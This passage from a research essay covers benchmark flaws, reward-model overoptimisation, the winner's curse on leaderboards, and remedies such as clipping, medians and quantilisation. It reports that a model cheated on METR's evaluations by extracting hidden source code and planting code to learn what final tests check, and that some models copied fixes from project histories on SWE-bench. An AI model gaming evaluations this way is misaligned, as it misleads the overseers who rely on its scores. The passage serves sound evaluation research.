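OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, so each had seen some of them in training. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, over three times the sampling error.

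OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit with AI agents found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some of these flaws raise scores, such as tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. These tests were the most common problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

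The remaining flaws, in 23% to 25% of tasks, mostly make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 77%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of them. They may have guessed what the tests required, which is partly a real skill. Some models instead copied fixes from the projects' own histories, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings for that reason.

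A flaw that lowers every model's score by the same number of points doesn't change which model comes first. The errors that can put the wrong model first therefore come from differences between models in their exposure to the answers, their tendency to cheat, and how well the harness suits them.

One question out of 500 can change a score by only 0.2 percentage points, and independent errors on many questions mostly cancel. A test can still have large errors because leaked answers, cheating or an unsuitable harness can affect a hundred questions in the same direction.

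### How much cheating can change an estimate

METR (2026) found an extreme case of this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

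METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, while METR's usual uncertainty is about one doubling. The middle estimate is uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most important long tasks.

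METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. But based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of its best competitors, so the highest figure is almost certainly a gross overestimate. The lowest may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. An evaluator who failed to notice the cheating would have reported the highest figure.

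### A few gross errors

A simple mixture model shows how such errors affect selection. Suppose true capability and ordinary error are both normally distributed across candidates, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 points respectively. Another 15 undeserved points are added to the scores of 1% of candidates, chosen at random. The table gives the winner's average true capability, in points above the average candidate's.

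| Number of candidates | No gross errors | 1% gross errors | Chance that the winner has a gross error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 3.8 | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 6.3 | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 10.9 | 8.1 | almost 100% |

If 1% of candidates have gross errors, about ten in a pool of 1,000 will have them, and one of those ten nearly always gets the highest score. The developer has in effect taken the best of ten, so the gross errors do as much harm as discarding the other 990 candidates.

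This happens without a power law. All the gross errors have the same size, so the tail of the error is as light as a normal tail, only 15 points further out. Selection gets worse between 10 and 100 candidates, then recovers because the developer starts to choose the best among the candidates with gross errors. If the sizes of the gross errors followed a power law, the gain would eventually disappear. A developer who saw only the first two rows couldn't tell whether selection would recover or the gain would disappear.

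The audits and METR's estimates are good evidence that gross errors exist and are far more common than a normal distribution fitted to sampling error would predict. They aren't yet evidence of a power law. Testing for one would require data on both small and large errors from many models, but the audits count broken tasks, and METR's case is one model. People are also more likely to investigate a score that looks absurd, so the known cases probably overrepresent the largest errors. Percentage scores, unlike time horizons, also have an upper limit. A model whose true accuracy is 80% can score at most 20 points too high, which leaves little room for a power law in that direction.

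### Early tests of reward models

Reward models can score as many outputs as a researcher wants, so their tails are easier to study. Kwa and colleagues ran the first tests for catastrophic Goodhart in 2024. They used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha.

They gave each reward model 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts for Starling to score. Then they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and plotted the Hill estimator, which should level off if the tail is a power law.

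The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the texts by Llama both looked approximately normal. The Hill plot for the Llama texts never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than that of a normal distribution, and one outlier suggested a heavy tail, but the Hill plot was also consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because nobody would start training from a model that writes random tokens.

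Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts directly. An algorithm made 1,000 rounds of changes to a text, keeping those that raised Starling's score. The best text it found scored only 2.24, and Llama had a probability of about e^(−1340) of writing it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and an average score only about 0.026 higher. Keeping the best of 630,000 ordinary Llama outputs would raise the score far more for the same divergence.

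These results count against the worst case, in which a reward model gives enormous scores to outputs that are easy to reach. But the samples were too small to test for outputs rarer than about one in 16,000 or 30,000, and a failed search may only mean that the algorithm was weak. The tests also measured the score, not the error. Kwa and colleagues considered a light-tailed score a strong indication of light-tailed error, because capability and error would otherwise have to cancel out at the extremes. Even if error is light-tailed, selecting by score may not be safe when error depends on capability.

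### The tail-excess statistic

Gui and colleagues measure the harm directly, without estimating the shape of any tail. They rank all the answers to a question by score and compare the best-ranked answers with the rest. With g(u) again standing for the average capability of answers at rank u, the tail excess above rank τ is

(1 / (1 − τ)) ∫_τ^1 g(u) du − (average capability of all answers).

For questions with right and wrong answers, the tail excess is the accuracy of the top-scoring answers minus the accuracy of a random answer. If a model is right 60% of the time but its four highest-scoring answers out of 32 are right only 55% of the time, the tail excess is −5 percentage points. A negative value means that choosing from the top-scoring answers is less accurate than choosing at random.

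Like best-of-N, the statistic depends only on ranks. Its main drawback is that it requires knowing which answers are right. It also describes only the part of the ranking that it averages over. The top eighth of answers is most relevant to choosing the best of about 8, and is of little use for judging the best of 1,000.

### The failure on MATH-500

Tulu, the reward model that failed on mathematics problems when given answers without the questions, lost 6.0 points of accuracy (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8) between its best N and N = 256.

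This was the only supported decline among the 16 combinations of task, reward model and input. None of the four reward models failed on either task when given both the question and the answer. The other three models also had no clear decline without the question, and one of them, Skywork Qwen3-4B, had a larger tail excess without the question (10.1 points) than with it (8.4 points).

The missing question doesn't seem to fully explain Tulu's result. When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual format, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, and when they attached each answer to the wrong question, it fell by 1.0 point. Either drop could easily have been chance. The version that failed also presented the answer as if the user had written it, and Tulu was probably reacting at least partly to this unfamiliar format.

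Length wasn't the cause either, because Tulu's top-scoring answers in the failed version were slightly shorter than the others. They also gave the final answer in the expected box less often. A change that a person would consider a technical detail had moved wrong answers to the top of the ranking.

### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

A broader test used a public collection of answers written by four language models, with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task. The five tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and programming. Thirteen reward models had scored all the answers, which gives 65 pairs of reward model and task.

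Tail excess for the top four answers was negative in six pairs, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. The next table shows these six. Rank accuracy measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones; random scores would get 50%.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, in points | Best N | Fall in accuracy from best N to N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
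| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Eurus was the only reward model that clearly helped at first and then did harm as N increased. For the four reward models whose best N is 1, any selection made the result worse on average.

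Starling 7B, in the last row, is the model whose scores looked light-tailed in the tests by Kwa and colleagues. A developer who used it to choose among 32 programs would have done 16.5 points worse than by picking at random. Light-tailed scores did not prevent this, because on these programs the higher scores tended to go to the worse programs.

That also limits what the six failures show about tails. Four of the six reward models ranked programs worse than a coin flip would, and the other two did hardly better, so an ordinary accuracy check on programming questions would have found all of them. Gui and colleagues tested this by using half the prompts to predict where fewer candidates would clearly help on the other half. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, tail excess scored 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the highest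 scores, measured without knowing which answers were right, scored 0.355, no better than guessing. This is some of the best evidence that the tail of a score is a poor substitute for knowing which high-scoring answers are right.

The top-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more often valid code with the right function name and some documentation. They were less likely to include examples or checks. The reward models may have given higher scores to code that looked polished, although the comparison can't prove that.

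Failure also depended on which language model had written the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five failing reward models also changed sign between language models. A reward model that works well with one language model can therefore fail after the developer switches to another.

Thirty-two answers per prompt are too few to rule out failures deeper in the tail. *Best-of-Tails* generated 4,096 answers per prompt with three small language models and tested best-of-N selection with four reward models, for N up to 1,024. On two mathematics benchmarks and parts of MMLU, accuracy typically rose and then fell as N grew. Both results are consistent with most reward models being safe for selecting among a few dozen answers but many being unsafe for selecting among a thousand.

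### Tails that differ between prompts

*Best-of-Tails* also applied a version of the Hill estimator to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests, with 1,024 answers per prompt. The estimates varied widely, and the paper describes the rewards as light-tailed for some prompts and heavy-tailed for others.

The paper uses these terms in an unusual way. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and models the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). A heavy tail means a large κ, so that many answers score near the maximum. For κ = 2, about 32% of answers score above 0.9, while for κ = 0.1 only one in 10 billion does. The paper therefore finds that high scores are common for some prompts and extremely rare for others. This isn't evidence that the error has a power-law tail for any prompt.

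Language models that grade answers by following written instructions, usually called judges, also vary from case to case. Messing had three judges rate 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreement between judges about particular answers for another 16.7%. Nearly all the disagreement was about a few borderline answers. When a judge rated the same answer repeatedly, the variance was about 33 times as large for answers about sex crimes as for answers that gave specialised advice.

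*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on whether an AI agent had used its software tools correctly. Changing the temperature moved one judge's agreement with the right verdict by at most 0.6 points. Replacing a detailed scoring guide with a one-sentence instruction lowered that agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points on work produced by one model. With a different judge and a different model, the effect differed in size and, on hard cases, in direction.

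Differences in error variance between prompts can produce what looks like a power law. If the errors on each prompt are normal but some prompts have a much larger variance than others, the pooled errors have a heavier tail than any normal distribution. The Student t distribution arises this way, from normal errors whose variance varies at random. A researcher who pooled grading errors from thousands of prompts could therefore fit a power law quite well even if no single prompt's errors followed one.

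Which error tail matters depends on what the developer is comparing. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so only the tail for that prompt matters, and a normal error there is fairly harmless if it is independent of capability. The pooled tail matters when a developer compares whole models and some have much noisier scores than others because of their harness or their tendency to cheat.

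## Choosing the best model from a leaderboard

The top model on a leaderboard is usually less capable than its score suggests, even if every score is right on average, because picking the highest score favors models whose errors happened to raise their scores, and a new test won't repeat that luck. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied this effect, more commonly called the winner's curse, in decisions that rank options by estimated value. In the notation used so far, its size is the average error X of the candidate with the highest score U.

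Suppose three options are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. If the options' true values are instead spaced 1 standard error apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and if they are spaced 2 apart, it falls to 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected an error in their original simulation. They had first reported 0.22 and 0.05 for the two unequal cases, so clear gaps between options reduce the overestimate less than they had thought.

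For two models with a true gap of Δ and independent normal errors with standard error σ, the winner's curse has a simple formula,

√2 σ φ(Δ / (√2 σ)),

where φ is the standard normal density. It is largest when the models are equally capable.

### More models and heavier tails

If all the models are equally capable, the winner's curse is the expected value of the largest error. The table shows this value in standard errors, assuming the errors are independent and have equal variance.

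| Equally capable models | Normal error | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

With ten models, the tail makes almost no difference. Beyond that, the power-law overestimate grows like N^(1/3), where N is the number of models, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in N.

On a real leaderboard, all the models answer the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises their scores together and doesn't help any of them to win. This reduces the overestimate. If the errors are normal and those of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate is √0.5, or 71%, of the value in the table.

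A heavy tail in capability also helps, by spreading the best models further apart. If capability is normally distributed, the best of 100 models leads the second by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and the best of 10,000 by only about 0.25. If capability follows a pure power law with exponent 3, the average lead is 2.4 standard deviations among 100 models and 11 among 10,000. With power-law capability and normal errors, the winner's curse becomes less important as the leaderboard grows. If errors also follow a power law, the winner's average error shrinks to zero as the leaderboard grows only if their exponent exceeds capability's by more than 1.

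### Estimates from fourteen benchmarks

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks with a version of the bootstrap, a method that imitates new data by resampling the old. From a benchmark with n tasks, they drew a smaller number m at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They recorded how far the new winner's score on the resample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over thousands of resamples, multiplied it by √(m/n), and subtracted the result from the top score.

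For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the resample size m is 268. Resampling all 500 would treat small gaps due to luck as real and so underestimate how easily similar models change places.

The next table shows some of the results. The last column gives the number of models that the benchmark can't separate from the leader because their plausible ranks overlap too much with the leader's.

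| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

An adjustment of 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Two systems tied for first place. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%.

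The adjustment is also much smaller than the simple table suggests. The standard error of one score is about 1.8 points, so if all 173 models were equally capable and their errors were independent, the overestimate would be about 4.9 points. The actual models differ in capability and answer the same tasks, and both facts reduce the overestimate.

In a simulation with known true capabilities, based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overestimate from 1.41 points to 0.21. But it can subtract too much. When one model is right 60% of the time and its only rival 50%, the true overestimate on 500 tasks is under 0.01 points, but the correction subtracts 0.18.

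### Choosing among prompts

The winner's curse also arises when a developer tries many prompts on one model and reports the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), using eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two automatic methods to search for good prompts under four budgets, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions.

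Their method, SIREN, repeatedly splits these questions in two, uses one half to weight the prompts and the other half to score them, and averages the results. The best prompt's ordinary score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

Most of the larger gaps probably come from a difference between selection rules rather than a winner's curse. The reference value assumes the developer picks prompts at random with SIREN's weights, which are nearly equal. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. The best prompt therefore beats the reference partly because it really is better than the others on the shortlist. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps mix estimation error with differences between selection rules.

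Comparing the ordinary score with one of the alternative methods in the same tables isolates the curse better. That method picks the single best prompt on half of the questions and scores it on the other half, over ten splits. The ordinary score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this estimate on average for each combination of subject and search method. Some of that gap arises because picking the best prompt is less reliable with half of the questions than with all of them.

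### What a correction can change

Correcting the top score downward doesn't change which model earned it. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that people often confuse. Suppose the top score is 80, the model that earned it has a true capability of 77, and the best available model has a true capability of 78. The score overstates the chosen model's capability by 3 points and the best available model's by 2. The 1-point difference is the regret, the capability lost by choosing the wrong model.

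In their simulations of experiments with competing treatments, no correction did best on every measure. Uncorrected averages worked best when the treatments differed a lot, and methods that select on one part of the data and evaluate on another worked best when the treatments were similar. They recommend the uncorrected averages for minimizing regret. This suits a developer who only wants to know which model to use, but someone who also has to decide whether the winner is worth its price needs a corrected score.

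### Corrections under heavy tails

Both methods for language models assume bounded scores on separate tasks and use the central limit theorem to treat the error in an average score as approximately normal. This is reasonable for error that comes from chance in the choice of questions, because a right-or-wrong task can't produce an extreme value and the theory behind the bootstrap allows any correlation between models on the same task.

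Unbounded task scores, such as the profit an AI agent earns, could violate this assumption. If they followed a power law with exponent 1.5, the error in an average over n tasks would shrink like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so the factor √(m/n) would be wrong.

A more serious problem is error that stays the same in every resample. Suppose a model gains 15 points because its training data included answers to questions throughout the benchmark. Every resample and every held-out half has about the same share of questions with leaked answers, so the extra points look like capability. They also give the model a clear lead, and the correction is smallest for clear leaders, so the method may subtract almost nothing from a score that is 15 points too high. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked answers, selective reporting and repeated submissions can add biases beyond the luck that their method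 corrects.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example where splitting the data doesn't help. An estimated model predicts the outcomes of many treatments accurately overall but is badly wrong about the treatment it ranks highest. It predicts an outcome close to the best achievable for that treatment, whose true outcome is zero. The overestimate can be arbitrarily large because it comes from a wrong model, which more data of the same kind wouldn't fix.

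Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before choosing a model, the developer replaces each score with the expected capability of a model with that score. If the assumed distributions are right, the winner's curse disappears, because the estimate already allows for luck. The argument also holds for heavy-tailed distributions, although they change the calculation of expected capability.

In the earlier example of gross errors, capability and ordinary error had standard deviations of 3 and 2 points. Without gross errors, the usual formula multiplies a model's lead over the average score by 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69, so a model that scores 20 points above average has an expected capability 13.8 points above average. If 1% of models have scores inflated by 15 points, a model with a score that high is almost certainly one of them, and its expected capability is only about 3.5 points above average.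 The Bayesian correction works in both cases, but only if the developer knows how common gross errors are.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard may not show every candidate that took part in the selection. Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes from users, who compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested many private versions there before releasing one. They identified 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. (Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

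Researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to a leaderboard to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They also simulated a developer who submits many versions and publishes the best score. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. If the versions' measured scores are normally distributed, these gains imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, respectively. The result therefore depends mostly on how much the simulated versions vary.

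LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not separate luck from real differences between versions, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best version.

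A rough calculation supports LMArena on how much luck can add to a score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the largest of 50 normal errors averages 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. The scores of the two identical copies had 95% intervals of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point difference between them is unremarkable. At that precision, the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 21 points from luck, so the winner's curse is larger when versions get fewer votes.

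Fresh votes gradually remove this overestimate. If the published score weights old and new votes equally, an 11-point overestimate after 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. LMArena also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

New votes can't correct a difference between what voters like and what a developer or customer wants. If a version was selected because voters like its style, it will keep its high score when new votes are collected. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatically judged set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and no human votes, so the result doesn't show how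 much a model would gain on the Arena itself. The experiment still suggests that developers can improve a model on Arena-style prompts without improving it much on other tasks.

The tail of the voting error matters little in this dispute, because scores based on thousands of votes should have nearly normal sampling errors.

### ImageNet on new images

One direct way to check whether benchmark gains transfer is to rebuild the test with new questions. The best-known attempt, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), followed the original procedures to make new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell clearly on both, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

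If heavy-tailed error had put the best models on top, they would have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost the least. A test that is harder by the same amount for every model explains the result better. Suppose accuracy follows a normal curve in capability, as in the normal link function described earlier, and the new images shift every model down by 0.35 units on that curve. Models with accuracies of 60% and 80% then fall to 46% and 69%, so a 20-point lead grows to 23 points.

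Part of the drop came from how the researchers chose the new images. They matched old and new images by how often human annotators agreed with the label, which they estimated from about ten annotators per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that noise in these estimates had caused a version of the winner's curse, making the new test harder than intended. Accuracy on the replication was 12 points lower than on the original with ten annotators per image, and 14 points lower with five.

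### Language models on new and reworded questions

For language models, the split-half test by Xu and colleagues comes closest to using fresh questions. They ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half, 200 times per benchmark. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the top model's score fell by 2.4 points and the fifth-placed model's by 1.2. Their correction, which assumes nearly normal error, predicted all but 0.7 points of the top model's fall. This result is consistent with ordinary luck in the choice of tasks. However, the test can't detect leaked answers, because both halves come from the same public benchmark.

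Rewording the questions can reveal some memorization, although it still tests the same facts. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrased questions, and to 54.5% on questions that referred to things indirectly. On the indirect questions, GPT-4o gained 0.6 points, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6. A model 10 points behind Qwen on the original questions could be ahead on the indirect ones.

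Luck in the original scores can't easily explain an average fall of 7 points, because nobody selected these models for their scores. The fall could come from models having memorized the original wording, or from rewording that made the questions harder or less clear. A normal distribution fits the six changes as well as a heavy-tailed one does, even with the two large losses. The changes have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and none is more than 1.3 standard deviations from their average.

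*The Wording Effect* (2026) compared eight models on three benchmarks under many phrasings of each question. On average, the share of questions a model answered correctly under every phrasing was 74.7 percentage points lower than the share it answered correctly under at least one. When the wording changed, strong models mostly lost correct answers and weak models mostly gained them. The correlation between original accuracy and net loss of correct answers was 0.98.

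This pattern doesn't show that strong models rely more on familiar wording. The correlation would be high even if every model were equally sensitive to wording, because a model that starts with 90% right has nine times as many answers that can become wrong as answers that can become right. The 74.7-point gap also depends on the number of phrasings, because it is the difference between the best and worst results and widens as more phrasings are tried.

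If memorization were the main cause of lower scores on paraphrased questions, the drop should be larger on older benchmarks, which have had more time to enter training data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that more models scored higher on the original questions than on paraphrases on older benchmarks, but the correlation was only −0.33 and not statistically significant.

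### Changes in rank without new questions

Rankings can also change when the same questions are marked differently. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and checked the models' free-form answers against the correct ones. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably in the ranking. Both may be unusually good at using the options to find the answer, a skill that most users don't need.

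*SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but added stricter tests of the submitted code. The rank correlation between the old and new results for 30 agents was 0.79, equivalent to a typical move of five or six places. An earlier effort to strengthen the tests had given a correlation of 0.98, equivalent to fewer than two places. Since the tasks were identical, luck in choosing them can't explain the changes in rank. The agents must have differed in how often their code passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones.

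These changes show that some errors differ enough between models to change which one wins, but they don't show how heavy the tail of the error distribution is. Weak tests, leaked answers and skill with multiple-choice options could each produce moderate errors in many models or very large errors in a few. A power law would produce occasional losses far larger than the rest, and six models or thirty agents are too few to show whether such losses occur.

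## Selecting well when the tail of the error is unknown

A correction for the winner's curse lowers the top score but leaves the same candidate on top. To choose a better candidate, a developer has to change the scores, measure more than once, or select less aggressively. Some of these methods require answers whose true quality the developer already knows, and the others rely on assumptions about the errors.

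### Bounding the score

Clipping replaces every score above a chosen cap with the cap itself. Kwa and colleagues note that training on a bounded reward can't lead to catastrophic Goodhart. Pinsker's inequality implies that if scores lie in a range of width w, a KL divergence of D nats can raise their average by at most w√(D/2). In the earlier example of scores with tail x^(−3), a policy raised its average score by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If the developer clips those scores at 10, they lie between 1 and 10, and the same divergence can raise the average by at most 0.9.

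This removes the incentive to pursue rare, enormous scores, but training can still reinforce an error that reliably earns the maximum. For example, if a certain phrase always scores 10, the model can learn to put it in every answer.

Unlike a strictly increasing rescaling, clipping affects best-of-N, because every candidate above the cap ties for first place. If the developer breaks ties at random, the winner among many candidates is a random draw from those above the cap. In the earlier pool, where 10% of candidates are good and errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the best of 1,000 is good about 17% of the time. A cap that the top 10% of scores exceed raises that chance to 39%. If the errors are normal instead, the same cap lowers the chance from about 71% to 33%, so clipping protects against heavy-tailed errors but can make selection much worse when the tails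 are light.

Clipping also hides real extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits really are heavy-tailed. Suppose one strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other day, while a second earns 0.5 every day. Their true daily averages are −9.01 and 0.5. If the developer clips daily profit to between −1 and 1, the first average rises to 0.98 while the second stays at 0.5, so training favors the first strategy. Clipping does less harm when the raw score isn't exactly the goal. For instance, researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in the game score to between −1 and 1.

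### Means and medians of repeated tests

A developer can also score each candidate on several independent tests and take the mean or median. Suppose the chance that one test's error exceeds x is x^(−2) for large x, and errors average zero. A single test's error then has a 1% chance of exceeding 10. The mean of three errors exceeds 10 if their sum exceeds 30, which usually takes a single error above 30 and has a chance of about 3 × 30^(−2), or 0.3%. The median exceeds 10 only if at least two of the three errors do, which has a chance of about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%.

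| Number of tests | Chance that the mean error exceeds 10 | Chance that the median error exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1 in 80 million |

Averaging n power-law errors multiplies the probability of a large error by n^(1−a) but leaves the exponent a unchanged. If a is below 1, averaging makes large errors more common. The median of three errors has exponent 2a, and the median of five has 3a, so taking the median can change whether capability or error has the heavier tail. If the exponents are 3.5 for capability and 2 for error, they differ by more than 1, so selection on one test eventually gains nothing. The median of three such tests has an error exponent of 4, so capability has the heavier tail and most of the highest scorers are exceptionally capable.

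In the pool with 10% good candidates, the top scorer among 1,000 is good about 17% of the time when ranked by one test, 32% by the mean of three tests, and 62% by their median. With enough candidates, the median's success rate would also fall back to 10%, because capability is bounded in that pool and the median's error still follows a power law.

The median is slightly worse than the mean when errors are normal, because its variance is larger (by about 35% for three tests). It also suits repeated tests of the same ability better than tests of different abilities. If a model is brilliant at mathematics but ordinary at two other subjects, the median of its three scores won't reflect its strength in mathematics.

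Testing every candidate three times triples the cost, so a developer may prefer to retest only the leaders. The shortlist then has to be longer than the likely number of gross errors. In the earlier example, where 1% of 1,000 candidates had scores inflated by 15 points, a shortlist of ten would consist mostly of those candidates. A shortlist of fifty would also include about forty of the highest scorers among the other candidates.

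### Flaws that the tests share

If each test's error is S + E, where S is the same on every test of a candidate and E is independent between tests, then the mean and the median of the candidate's scores both contain all of S, however many tests the developer runs.

Suppose one in ten of the errors above 10 has a shared cause. The median of three tests then exceeds 10 about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as if all the errors were independent. The median of nine tests still exceeds 10 about 0.1% of the time, compared with once in 80 million if the errors were independent. After the first few tests, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

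Shared flaws seem likely in practice. A second grader can't correct for leaked answers if both graders mark the same leaked questions. In the study by Gui and colleagues, the six reward models that failed on programming all tended to give top scores to polished but wrong programs, so their median score might also favor such programs. But Gui and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization in some settings, which is consistent with the models sharing only some of their flaws.

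### Drawing at random from the top

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection directly. The developer picks a fraction q and draws at random from the top q of outputs by score, instead of taking the best one. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected harm before selection.

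If one output in a million from the base model is disastrous, drawing from the top 1% produces a disaster at most once in 10,000 outputs. The bound requires no labels and no assumptions about the errors or how they depend on capability. It is useful only if the harm is rare in the base model. If one output in a thousand is disastrous, the bound for the top 1% is 10%.

Best-of-N has the same bound with N in place of 1/q, so the best of 10 is as safe by this measure as a draw from the top 10%. But a developer who quantilises can generate more candidates without selecting harder. A draw from the top 100 of 1,000 answers still multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 10, whereas the best of 1,000 can multiply it by up to 1,000. The bound applies to one choice, so if the developer draws from the top 10% at each of ten successive steps, a particular sequence of steps can become up to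 10¹⁰ times as likely.

The bound doesn't determine which q gives the most capability. In the pool with Student t errors, a draw from the top 10% is good 39% of the time, but a draw from the top 1% is good only 26% of the time. With normal errors the top 1% would be better, so the developer still has to guess or measure the tail to choose q.

### A cap chosen from labelled answers

Gui and colleagues use answers whose correctness is known to choose N. They split the prompts for each task into two halves. On one half, they compute the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 minus the accuracy of a random answer. If the tail excess is negative, they cap N at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise they leave N at 32. They measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

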